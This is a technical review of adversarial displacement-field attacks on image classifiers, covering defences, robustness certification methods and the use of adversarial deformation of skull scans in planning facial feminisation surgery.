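Moving pixels by less than a third of a pixel made an ordinary network misclassify almost every image. But the fields need not be smooth, since neighbouring pixels can move 0.6 pixels relative to each other.

Joint training with several steps raised accuracy against displacement by 15 points and lowered clean accuracy by nine points, compared with training on pixel changes. Training on displacement alone gave higher accuracy than joint training on both displaced and clean images, so joint training is worthwhile only for a defender who also expects pixel changes.

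The one-step version loses only 3.5 points of clean accuracy relative to standard training, but its measured robustness is partly due to a weak test. When Zhang and Wang increased the pixel-value attack from 20 steps to 100, the model's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. They ran the displacement and combined attacks for 20 steps, so accuracy under those attacks might also fall with a longer search.

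Sun and colleagues also cover rotations and translations. Their training sums four losses, for clean images, pixel changes, displacement fields and whole-image transformations. At every step, they adjust the weights to bring the four weighted losses as close together as possible while keeping the total for the three attacks at a preset level. A higher level gives the attacks more weight and clean images less.

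On CIFAR-10, with strong pixel changes in training, they compared this with giving each loss the same weight:

| Training | No attack | Pixel changes | Displacement field | Whole-image transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.4% | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| Equal weights | 56.4% | 64.1% | 82.5% | 51.4% |
| Chosen weights, lowest attack level | 82.6% | 53.7% | 80.1% | 66.6% |

As in Sun and colleagues' other experiments, the accuracies under attack are averages over several attack strengths, measured on correctly classified images. With chosen weights, the network kept nearly all its resistance to displacement fields and lost nine points of clean accuracy instead of 35. The last column probably overstates robustness, because they used gradients to search for the transformations.

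### Training within a perceptual distance

Joint training still requires the defender to list the attacks in advance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tries to avoid this by training against any change that a person would barely notice. It measures visibility with LPIPS:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a list of a neural network's activations for image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. For each training image, the method searches for a version x′ with a high loss and d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A penalty applies when the distance exceeds ε. The search changes pixel values freely, without a displacement field, so it may add noise, alter colours or imitate a shifted edge.

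An ℓ∞ bound wide enough to include a shifted edge would also allow enough noise to ruin the picture. LPIPS gives more similar distances to changes that people find equally visible. In a study of about 14,000 judgements, participants saw two images for one second each and said whether they were the same. Across the attacks tested, average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

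The defence comes in two versions. One measures LPIPS with the classifier that is being trained, and the other with a separate AlexNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, stAdv | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 46.4% | 72.6% | 51.3% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 64.5% | 75.7% | 39.0% |

Neither version was trained on stAdv images, yet both resisted stAdv far better than networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. Their clean accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with standard training. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version beat ordinary stAdv training, but stAdv training with twice the bound beat both.

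Robustness to stAdv doesn't extend to every barely visible change. An attack that searches the whole perceptual region reduced the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4%. The defence protects against known attacks better than earlier defences do, but it doesn't achieve the goal of its training, which is robustness across that whole region.

### Cleaning images with a generative model

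Purification leaves the classifier as it is and tries to repair the image first. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. DiffPure mixes the incoming image with random noise:

x_noisy = √s · x_adv + √(1 − s) · noise

The fraction s sets how much of the image remains after noise is added. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier classifies the result. If the noise is strong enough to hide the attacker's changes but not the object, the rebuilt image should show the object without those changes.

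This reasoning suits small pixel changes better than displacement. Moving an edge can change a pixel from black to white, and a slightly bent object still looks natural, so the diffusion model is unlikely to straighten it. Purification may still help by disturbing the exact arrangement of pixels that the attack relies on. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports that DiffPure largely outperformed earlier defences under several strong attacks, including stAdv. It also reports that purification is too slow for real-time use and can't defend against changes to an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

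Later work casts doubt on how robust these defences are. The noise differs on every run, and computing gradients through the many denoising steps takes a lot of computation, so an attack can fail because its gradients are poor. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites earlier experiments which found that the gains from diffusion models had been overestimated. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a diffusion defence on only 64 correctly classified images and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 steps of an attack that averages gradients over random runs.

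*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clean accuracy of 89.2% for a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet defended with DiffPure. That is about six points below the undefended Wide ResNet that Zhang and Wang trained. The defended network's accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under an attack that averages gradients over random runs.

Their own method blurs the image and then restores the detail with a diffusion model built to sharpen low-resolution pictures. It kept 92.5% accuracy on clean images and 80.9% under the averaging attack, but the attack's gradients passed through the diffusion model and not the blur. When Xiao and colleagues tested blurring as a defence, stAdv regained almost all its effectiveness once the gradient included the blur, so an attack that did the same here might lower the 80.9% figure too.

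Dai and colleagues also did not test displacement attacks. They used pixel-value attacks and images that a diffusion model generates to fool the classifier, and accuracy was only 34.0% under one of the diffusion attacks. Results for stAdv or Elastic on defences from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so the best evidence on displacement still comes from older networks.

### A segmentation model trained on learned deformations

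*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) also uses displacement fields in training, but to keep a model's uncertainty estimates useful on unfamiliar kinds of images. It starts from SAM2, a model that outlines whichever object a user clicks on and gives each outline a single confidence score. That score doesn't show which parts of the outline are doubtful, so the paper's version, RUAC, estimates uncertainty for every pixel.

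A second network produces the distortions. It takes SAM2's internal features and the correct outline of the object, and predicts a displacement for every pixel, with a bound on each component. The training procedure applies the same displacement field to the image and the outline, so the outline still matches the distorted object. Shifting the whole image and outline together would teach the model little about shape. Local bending is more useful, and Zhou and colleagues target it at boundaries and thin structures.

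stAdv and Elastic run a new search for every image, whereas this network learns to predict a harmful field in one go. It trains alongside the segmentation model through a gradient reversal layer, which does nothing on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. One backward pass therefore adjusts the segmentation model to lower the loss and the deformation network to raise it. A similar network alters the colours and contrast of objects. Neither runs after training.

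Zhou and colleagues trained on one video dataset and tested on 23 others. They scored the outlines out of 100 for overlap and boundary accuracy:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pixel-wise uncertainty, no distortions | 79.9 |
| Added deformations | 80.4 |
| Added colour and contrast changes | 80.7 |
| Added random noise | 80.8 |
| Deformations with colour and contrast changes | 81.6 |

The full method also improved uncertainty estimates on the new datasets. The share of cases in which the model was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 55.4% to 63.7% (guessing would give about 50%). On the dataset used for training, that share fell from 86.9% to 81.6%.

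These scores measure performance on new kinds of image, not on images that an attacker has warped, so they don't show that RUAC resists displacement attacks. Learned deformations alone helped slightly less than random noise. They helped most when combined with the colour and contrast changes, adding about one point.

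## Proofs that no small displacement changes the label

When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful displacement field exists or the search missed it, and the success rate does not distinguish these cases. Ruoss and colleagues describe a handwritten digit for which the search missed one. Their attack found no field with displacements of up to 0.3 pixels that changed the label, but a check of all such fields could not prove the digit safe. Because that check was exact, a harmful field must exist.

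A certificate is a proof that every displacement field in a given set leaves one image's label unchanged. It holds against any attack that stays within the set, including attacks not yet invented. Most certificates rely on approximations, though, so a failed proof does not mean the network is vulnerable.

Earlier certificates covered added noise or simple motions such as rotation. Ruoss and colleagues produced the first certificates for free displacement fields. They limited each pixel's displacement to δ and the difference between adjacent pixels' displacements to γ.

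### The range of each pixel

The proof starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take when it may read from up to δ away in each direction. Between four neighbouring pixel centres, bilinear interpolation has the form

value = A + Bu + Cv + Duv

Within each region, the value is linear in u when v is fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur on the edges. It is also linear along each edge, so only the corners need checking. For δ below 1, the pixel grid divides the reachable square into four regions with nine distinct corners. The lowest and highest values at these corners give the exact range.

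If δ limits the length of the displacement instead, the reachable region is a disc, and the extreme value may lie on its edge. Finding it there requires solving a fourth-degree equation. Ruoss and colleagues avoid a gradient search because it could stop short of the true extreme, which would invalidate the proof.

For greyscale images without a neighbour bound, the ranges lose no information, because each pixel moves independently and any combination of values within them is possible. In a colour image, a pixel's three channels share one displacement, so some combinations are impossible. For example, if red increases to the right while blue decreases, a pixel cannot reach its highest red and highest blue at once. The verifier must still allow for such combinations, which makes the proof harder.

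### A two-pixel network

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the rest of the method with a tiny network. Its inputs are two adjacent pixels, L on the left with value 0 and R on the right with value 0.5. With δ = 0.5, L can take any value from 0 to 0.25 and R any value from 0.25 to 0.75. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, 2L − R + 0.25)

h₂ = max(0, R − L + 0.125)

The correct label's logit is h₂ − h₁ and the wrong label's is −2h₁. On the original image these are 0.625 and 0.

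The simplest verifier passes the ranges through the network one operation at a time. It finds that the correct logit lies between −0.375 and 0.875 and the wrong one between −1 and 0. The two ranges overlap, so the proof fails. But this calculation allows h₁ to be 0.5 in one logit and 0 in the other, although it is the same number in both. Subtracting the logits first gives a better result:

margin = (h₂ − h₁) − (−2h₁) = h₁ + h₂ ≥ R − L + 0.125 ≥ 0.125

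The margin is always positive, so no allowed displacement changes the label.

In a harder version of the network, the 0.125 in h₂ becomes −0.125, and the same argument gives only margin ≥ −0.125. The worst case in this calculation is L = R = 0.25, which requires each pixel to move half a pixel towards the other, so that both read from the point halfway between them. A neighbour bound of γ = 0.25 rules this out, but the bound applies to displacements, whereas the verifier works with pixel values.

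Ruoss and colleagues connect the two with linear bounds on each pixel's value. If l and r are the horizontal displacements of L and R, then

L ≤ 0.125 + 0.25l and R ≥ 0.5 + 0.5r

Substituting these into R − L − 0.125 gives margin ≥ 0.25 + 0.5r − 0.25l. The result depends on which displacements the verifier allows:

| Allowed displacements | Worst case | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| l and r anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 | r = −0.5, l = 0.5 | −0.125 |
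| The same, but at most 0.25 apart | r = −0.5, l = −0.25 | 0.0625 |

The linear bounds alone gain nothing, and the proof succeeds only when the verifier also uses smoothness.

The network was safe even without the neighbour bound. Since h₁ is at least 2L − R + 0.25 and h₂ is at least R − L − 0.125, their sum is at least L + 0.125, which is never below 0.125. The verifier missed this because it replaced h₁ with its lowest possible value, 0. A more precise verifier can therefore prove safety in cases like this, but it takes more computation.

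### Certified rates on small networks

Ruoss and colleagues used two main verifiers. The first, DeepPoly, passes linear bounds through the network, much as in the example, and a linear program applies the neighbour bound to all pixels together. The second uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents exactly whether each unit is on or off. It is more precise but much slower, so they limited it to five minutes per image.

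They tested 100 random images from each dataset. These are the shares certified at δ = 0.4 for a small MNIST network trained on displacement attacks and a small CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness to pixel changes:

| Neighbour bound γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, MILP | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 91% | 32% | 46% |
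| 0.01 | 75% | 98% | 35% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 77% | 99% | 37% | 69% |

A smoothness limit raises DeepPoly's certification rate on MNIST from 6% to 77%, but the 6% mostly reflects the verifier's imprecision, because MILP certified 89% of the images without the limit. On CIFAR-10, MILP's rate rises more than DeepPoly's, from 38% to 69%.

In the bottom row, γ = 0.001. Opposite corners of an MNIST image are 54 steps apart, so their displacements can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each direction, and the allowed fields are almost uniform translations of less than half a pixel. With γ = 0.1, the field can bend noticeably, with displacements going from −0.4 to 0.4 pixels over eight pixels, and the rates are much closer to those without a smoothness limit.

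The network classifies only 42.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the 69% rate is not a robust accuracy either. If the rate refers to correctly classified images, the network is both correct and provably stable on about 29% of all test images.

Using the neighbour bound also takes longer. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, DeepPoly's average time per MNIST image rose from 0.8 to 12 seconds, and MILP's time per CIFAR-10 image rose from 59 to 294 seconds. The largest network tested was a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 108,000 units and an accuracy of 27.7%. At δ = 0.4, MILP certified 87% of images without a neighbour bound, taking 446 seconds per image, and 89% with γ = 0.1, taking 1,168 seconds per image.

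The certified displacements are smaller than those that attacks typically use. On another small MNIST network, with no limit on how much neighbouring displacements could differ, MILP certified 95% of images for displacements of up to 0.3 pixels, 74% for up to 0.5, 33% for up to 0.7 and 13% for up to 0.9. In ADef's successful attacks on the MNIST networks that Alaifari and colleagues tested, the longest displacement in each field averaged more than one pixel.

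Ruoss and colleagues did not try to certify ImageNet networks. Computing the linear bounds takes about four minutes per photograph, but the greater obstacle is that ordinary networks are not provably robust and adversarially trained ones have very low certifiable accuracy.

They recommend specialised methods for rotations, partly because even a small rotation moves the pixels farthest from the centre a long way. On MNIST, δ = 0.4 allows a rotation of only about 1.7°. They also say that a rotation has large neighbour differences because of a singularity at its centre. This seems to be a mistake, since a rotation's neighbour differences are the same everywhere and only about 0.03 pixels at 1.7°. A simpler reason to use a specialised method is that one angle determines every pixel's displacement, so the proof can follow that angle instead of letting the pixels move separately.

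### Averaging over random displacements

*DeformRS* (2021) instead uses randomised smoothing. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which makes many randomly displaced copies of the image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Each pixel's horizontal and vertical displacements come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose the most common label has probability p_A under these random displacements and the runner-up has probability p_B. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every additional field f with

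‖f‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here ‖f‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. *Position* (2025) gives the same formula for smoothing with noise added to pixel values.

The guarantee holds because adding f only shifts the distribution of random fields. If f is short compared with σ, the shifted distribution overlaps heavily with the original, which limits how much the share of votes for each label can change. With σ = 1 pixel, p_A = 0.977 and p_B = 0.023, the radius is ½ · (2 + 2) = 2 pixels. A field of that length could, at worst, make the two labels tie.

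Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so *DeformRS* estimates it from 100,000 random fields per image. The certificate for an image has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a user who wants the guarantee has to classify many copies of each image.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At radius 2, *DeformRS* reports about 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. Unlike the rates in the table above, these are robust accuracies, because a misclassified image counts as a failure.

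The argument also requires that the attacker's displacements and the random ones be added together first, so that the image is interpolated only once. An attacker who submits a finished image has already interpolated it once, and the smoothed classifier interpolates it again. If the attacker moves the image half a pixel to the left and the random field moves it half a pixel back, the displacements cancel, but the two interpolations leave the image blurrier than the original. The theorem does not strictly cover this blur.

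### How small a radius of two pixels is

A radius of 2 sounds larger than δ = 0.4, but δ limits each pixel separately and the radius limits all of them together. Moving a 32 × 32 image by two pixels gives each of its 1,024 pixels a squared displacement of 4, so the norm is

√(1,024 × 4) = 64

The paper prints √(2MN) for an M × N image, which is only about 45 here. That is the norm of a shift by one pixel horizontally and one vertically. Either value is far outside the certified radius, as are some much smaller changes:

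| Displacement of a 32 × 32 image | ℓ2 norm of the field |
|---|---|
| One pixel moves by 2 pixels | 2 |
| Every pixel moves by 1/16 of a pixel | 2 |
| A 5 × 5 block moves by 1 pixel | 5 |
| The image rotates by 1° | 7.3 |
| The image moves by 2 pixels | 64 |
| The image rotates by 10° | 73 |

The certificate at radius 2 covers a large displacement of very few pixels or a tiny displacement of the whole picture, but not a one-pixel shift of even a small block. Ruoss and colleagues' set at δ = 0.4 includes fields with a norm of up to 18 on an image of this size, but none that move any pixel by two pixels. Neither set contains the other, so the certified rates are not comparable.

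Stronger noise cannot extend the certified radius far enough. Even if all 100,000 random copies receive the same label, statistical uncertainty limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying a two-pixel shift would therefore require a σ of about 17 pixels, more than half the image's width. Displacing every pixel independently by that much would make the image unrecognisable.

### Certifying a few parameters instead

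*DeformRS* avoids this problem for simple motions by adding the noise to their parameters. A translation has two parameters, so a two-pixel shift has a norm of 2 instead of 64, and this norm doesn't grow with the number of pixels. The random copies are also easier to classify, because each one is the intact picture shifted slightly.

The formula for the radius stays the same, but f is now the change in the parameters. This version works on ImageNet, where the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for rotations of up to 10° in either direction. *DeformRS* also applies it to scaling, general affine transformations and fields made from a few smooth waves. Of these, the wave fields most resemble those that stAdv and ADef produce, because they can bend part of a picture. But the guarantee covers only combinations of the chosen waves, and an attacker who moves pixels individually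 can easily produce a field outside that set.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have extended proofs for free displacement fields to large displacements or current models. Recent work concentrates on motions described by a few parameters, and the strictest proofs still apply only to small networks.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made exact proofs for rotation much faster. As an image rotates, each pixel's value traces a curve, which the method encloses between two straight lines. It first fits a line below the curve at a few sampled angles. The curve might dip below the line between those angles, so the method lowers the line by the largest dip that the curve's maximum slope allows. For example, if the gap between curve and line changes by at most 0.5 per degree, checking the centres of 250 equal pieces of a 1° interval leaves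 a possible dip of at most 0.001. A verifier then uses the lines as bounds on each pixel.

These are the results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Rotation | Accuracy without rotation | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
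| TinyImageNet | up to 5° either way | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s |

An earlier method, DeepG, certified the same shares on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but took 211 seconds per image on MNIST and 2,390 on CIFAR-10. Both networks are small: the MNIST network has four layers of adjustable weights and the CIFAR-10 network has five. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy is less than a third of ordinary accuracy, even though the rotations are smaller.

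The new speed helps because the verifier can split the range of angles into smaller pieces, where the curves are nearly straight. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images with 6° intervals and 98% with 1° intervals.

A moving camera produces a different kind of warp. When the camera turns or shifts, a flat object such as a road sign changes in perspective, and its near side may grow while its far side shrinks. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the same approach to these warps. For a camera turning sideways by up to 5°, they certified 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no images of German traffic signs. On MNIST, the rate depends strongly on the angle:

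| Largest sideways turn | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Certification was also tested on a classifier used to tell a pilot whether the runway is visible. It succeeded for only 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it turned by up to 1°.

Low certified rates are not direct evidence of errors, although Durand and colleagues describe these results as weaknesses of the networks. The bounds on the pixels include images that no camera movement can produce, and 178 of the proof attempts on traffic signs timed out. Splitting the range more finely would probably raise some of the rates, as it did for rotation. However, the runway classifier lacks a proof of safety for even very small camera movements, which matters if a regulator requires one.

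Methods for larger models usually provide less certainty. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* introduced GeoRobust, which searches for the worst combination of a few motions using only the model's outputs. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, developed a similar search and applied it to video classifiers. While running, their search estimates how fast the model's output can change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it could in theory settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that a network is robust. Cohen and colleagues therefore class it as unsound, meaning that its findings of robustness are not proofs.

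Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to avoid choosing the motions in advance. Ordinary smoothing adds noise equally in all directions, most of which do not resemble any natural change to an image. Their method finds the 500 training images most similar to the input and adds noise only along the directions in which those images vary. For a network that detects smiles in photographs of faces, increasing σ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowered certified accuracy from 93% to 45% with ordinary smoothing, but left it at 92% with their method.

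The same σ adds different amounts of noise in the two methods, so part of the advantage may come from certifying a smaller region. That region also extends in at most 500 directions, while even a small colour photograph has thousands of pixel values. The warped image from an attack like stAdv would almost always fall outside the region, so Niazi and colleagues' certificate does not cover displacement fields in general.

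## Adversarial deformation in planning facial surgery

The owner of a classifier can attack it to find out how an object's shape would have to change to receive a different label. In *AutoFFS*, Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues (2026) do this with skull scans. They compute a smooth displacement field that makes several classifiers label a male skull as female, and offer the deformed skull as a guide for facial feminisation surgery, in which surgeons reshape the forehead, jaw, chin and other parts of the face. Many transgender women choose this surgery as part of their transition.

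Surgeons already plan some of this work on a computer. *Virtual surgical planning guided osteotomy in facial feminization surgery* (Lacey, Khoong and Altman, 2026) reviewed seven studies and found that virtual planning shortened operations by about 13 minutes on average. In one of the studies, on 50 cadaver heads, accuracy was 95% with a virtual plan and 78% without. These results concern how well a surgeon carries out a plan, not which shape to aim for. *Innovations in gender affirmation* (Beyer, Abazi and colleagues, 2025) automated the design of jaw-cutting guides, which takes an expert 20 minutes, and reduced the time to under two minutes, but a clinician still decided where to cut. AutoFFS tries to supply the target shape.

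### From control points to a deformed skull

Friedrich and colleagues represent each skull as a grid of 256 × 256 × 128 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, whose values show where there is bone. They place a 32 × 32 × 32 lattice of control points over the scan and optimise three offsets for each point. This requires 98,304 numbers, compared with about 25 million if every voxel had its own displacement. All offsets start at zero, and those in the back half of the volume stay at zero so that only the face changes. The control points are meant to keep the field smooth, rather than to save queries as in black-box attacks.

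A cubic B-spline turns the offsets into a displacement for every voxel by taking a weighted average of the offsets at the 64 nearest control points, four along each axis. In one dimension, the displacement at a control point is 4/6 of that point's offset plus 1/6 of each neighbour's. If one point has an offset of 3 voxels and the others have none, the displacement is 2 voxels at that point, 1.4 halfway to the next point, 0.5 at the next point and 0 at the one after. *Nonrigid registration using free form deformations* (Rueckert, Sonoda and colleagues, 1999) used these splines to align breast scans.

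The warp works as in stAdv, but interpolates between eight voxels instead of four pixels. To get the gradient for a control point, the attack computes how displacing each nearby voxel would affect the loss and adds up these effects, weighted by the spline. Only edges contribute, which here are the bone's surfaces.

### One loss for six classifiers

The attack targets six networks at once and leaves their weights unchanged. Each network produces a single logit, positive for female and negative for male. It classifies both the deformed skull and its mirror image, which gives 12 logits l_m in all. The attack combines them into a smooth version of the minimum:

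l_min = −τ · log Σ_m exp(−l_m / τ)

L_adv = max(0, 4.5 − l_min)

Friedrich and colleagues set τ = 1. For logits of 3, 1 and −2, l_min is −2.06 and the loss is 6.56. The network with the logit of −2 gets 95% of the gradient weight, so the attack mainly targets whichever network most strongly classifies the skull as male.

Since l_min never exceeds the lowest logit, a loss of 0 means that every network gives "female" a probability of at least 98.9%. This attack is designed to go well past the decision boundary, where stAdv with κ = 0 stops. The mirror images encourage symmetric changes. Without them, the attack could reshape only the left side of the jaw if a network relied on that side.

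The optimiser minimises the sum of this loss and two smoothness penalties over 100 steps. Friedrich and colleagues had no correct answer to compare against, so they chose the settings by judging whether the resulting skulls looked anatomically plausible.

### Bending energy and total variation

The first penalty is the average squared first derivative of the displacement field, which grows when neighbouring voxels move differently. The second is bending energy, the average squared second derivative, which grows when the difference in displacement between neighbours changes from place to place.

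An affine motion is any combination of translation, rotation, scaling and shearing. Its displacement field has the form u(x) = Bx + c, where B is a fixed matrix and c a fixed vector. The first derivatives are the entries of B, and the second derivatives are all zero. Bending energy therefore leaves every affine motion free, while total variation, the penalty in stAdv, leaves only translation free. These are the approximate costs per voxel, with displacements in voxels and each pair of neighbours counted once:

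| Displacement field | Total variation | Squared first derivatives | Bending energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by any distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling by 5% | 0.15 | 0.0075 | 0 |
| Rotation by 10° | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Ripple 2 voxels high, 40 voxels long | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.0012 |
| Ripple 2 voxels high, 20 voxels long | 0.40 | 0.197 | 0.0195 |

Halving a ripple's wavelength doubles its total variation but multiplies its bending energy by 16, so limiting bending energy is especially effective against fine, noise-like patterns.

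Bending energy does not penalise affine motion. This is useful for aligning medical scans, because patients' heads may be at different angles, and *A survey on deep learning in medical image registration* (2023) points out that it can make a separate alignment step unnecessary. In planning surgery, however, an attack constrained only by bending energy could shrink the whole skull without penalty, which no surgeon can do. Shrinking could help the attack because male skulls are generally larger, and *Sex classification of 3D skull images using deep neural networks* (Noel, Chun Fat and colleagues, 2024) reports that scaling all skulls to the same size typically makes classifiers less accurate.

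AutoFFS closes this loophole with the first penalty, which discourages shrinking, and by keeping the back half of the skull fixed, which rules out any affine motion of the whole skull. Friedrich and colleagues also trained the classifiers on scans randomly scaled by up to 10%, which should make them less sensitive to size.

### How convincing the deformed skulls are

Surgeons normally plan from CT scans, but few healthy people have a CT scan of the whole skull. Friedrich and colleagues instead used MRI scans of 444 people with multiple sclerosis in Switzerland (152 male and 292 female), because the disease does not affect the skull. They used software to extract the bone from each scan. They kept 66 skulls for testing (30 male and 36 female) and deformed each of these towards the other sex.

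Eight networks of two related designs were trained; six were attacked and two were held out for evaluation. The attacked networks classified 82% to 94% of the real test skulls correctly, and the held-out networks 86% and 89%. The held-out networks gave the target label to every skull deformed by attacking all six networks, and to about 71% when the attack used only the most accurate network.

The 100% rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the held-out networks may share the attacked networks' flaws. They were trained on the same scans and differ mainly in depth. A deformation that fools six networks is likely to fool a similar seventh, whether or not it reflects real anatomy. The held-out networks also classified the deformed skulls more consistently than real ones, which suggests that the attack exaggerates the features they rely on.

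Friedrich and colleagues also compared whole groups of skulls, using the internal features of one held-out network. Their Morphological Fréchet Distance fits a normal distribution to each group's features and measures how much the two distributions differ:

| Groups compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the real female skulls | 0.24 |
| Feminised male skulls and real female skulls | 10.32 |
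| Real male skulls and real female skulls | 56.82 |

The deformation closes about 82% of the gap between the sexes, though the remaining distance is 43 times that between two halves of the female group. A second measure, which does not assume normal distributions, falls by 85%. But both measures depend on a network that the attack fools, so a deformation that exploited a flaw in that network could move its features in the same way.

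The human study is better evidence. Eleven people judged the sex of 80 skulls, half of them real and half deformed. They were right about 81% of the real skulls and chose the target sex for 63% of the deformed ones. They would have chosen the target sex about 19% of the time if the deformation had made no difference, so it clearly had a visible effect. However, people classified deformed skulls as the target sex less often than the networks did, and less often than they classified real skulls correctly. They were also less consistent when they judged the same deformed skull twice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.78 for real skulls and 0.43 for deformed ones.

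The 63% combines feminised and masculinised skulls, so it does not show how well the method works in the direction this surgery needs. Friedrich and colleagues do not describe the participants as surgeons, and they report no assessment by surgeons or patients. Beyer and colleagues had an experienced surgeon check their cutting guides, but judging whether a guide fits a jaw is much easier than judging whether a proposed face is good.

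### Anatomy or a classifier's flaw

Friedrich and colleagues own the networks, so they can compute gradients freely, which an outside attacker often struggles to do. They also don't need to make the change hard to notice. However, reaching the desired label doesn't by itself show success, as it would for an outside attacker. If the deformation produces the label "female" by exploiting a flaw in the networks, a surgeon who follows it might remove bone for no benefit.

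Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that the same optimisation problem, finding a small change that produces a desired output, yields both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise, such as a higher salary for a loan application to succeed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) calls the change found by DeepFool, the attack that ADef adapts, "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also treat adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations as formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in what the changed features mean to people.

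Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Adversarial examples must be misclassified, so a classifier that was always right would have none, but it would still have counterfactuals, since some inputs would receive other labels. A feminised skull is therefore an adversarial example if its correct label is still "male". A skull that never existed has no recorded sex to check, so expert judgement is the nearest substitute. The human study therefore matters more than the 100% rate, and its lack of surgeons is a serious gap.

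Freiesleben also defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different label. AutoFFS goes well past that point, so its result may include unnecessary changes. For example, it might narrow the cheekbones when changing the brow and chin would have been enough. Unnecessary changes matter more in surgery than in an attack on a photograph, because each one may mean another cut. A surgeon can exclude a region by fixing its control points at zero, but has to know which region to exclude.

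To guard against classifier flaws, Friedrich and colleagues used six networks and hid a random half of each scan during training so that the networks could not depend on one small region. They also tested the attack without the spline and the smoothness penalties, and it produced noise-like patterns instead of plausible skulls. This shows that the constraints are necessary, but also that the networks have flaws to exploit. Smoothness alone does not stop an attack from exploiting them, since ADef fooled an ImageNet network on two-thirds of photographs even with its widest filter.

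The location of the changes is more reassuring. The largest changes were at the chin, brow ridges, forehead and cheekbones, where anthropologists have found differences between the sexes, although nothing in the method specified these regions. Feminisation made the brow ridge and chin less prominent, as expected. Noel and colleagues found a similar pattern at the brow without using gradients. They added a small bump or dent at many points on a skull's surface and measured how each one changed a network's output. In several examples, a more prominent brow made the network more likely to classify the skull as male.

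A deformation can match anatomy in some places and be unreliable in others, because networks can also learn accidental differences between scans. In the 98 scans that Noel and colleagues used, the top of the skull was cut off at varying heights and some people's jaws were out of position. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the scans used for AutoFFS, which come from one Swiss patient group, do not represent the full range of ethnicities, ages and body types.

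Other methods restrict the search more tightly. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, alter an image's representation inside a generative model instead of its pixels, because ordinary gradient methods tend to produce adversarial examples. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) uses a diffusion model to turn an attack's changes into meaningful ones. A generative model of skulls could similarly discourage shapes that are smooth but anatomically impossible, although 444 scans may be too few to train a good one. UCSF's *3D Facial Analysis Shows Biologic Basis for Gender-Affirming Surgery* (2022) used no classifier and instead measured average differences between male and female faces. This avoids the risk of exploiting a network's flaws, but average differences do not show which changes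 would suit a particular patient.

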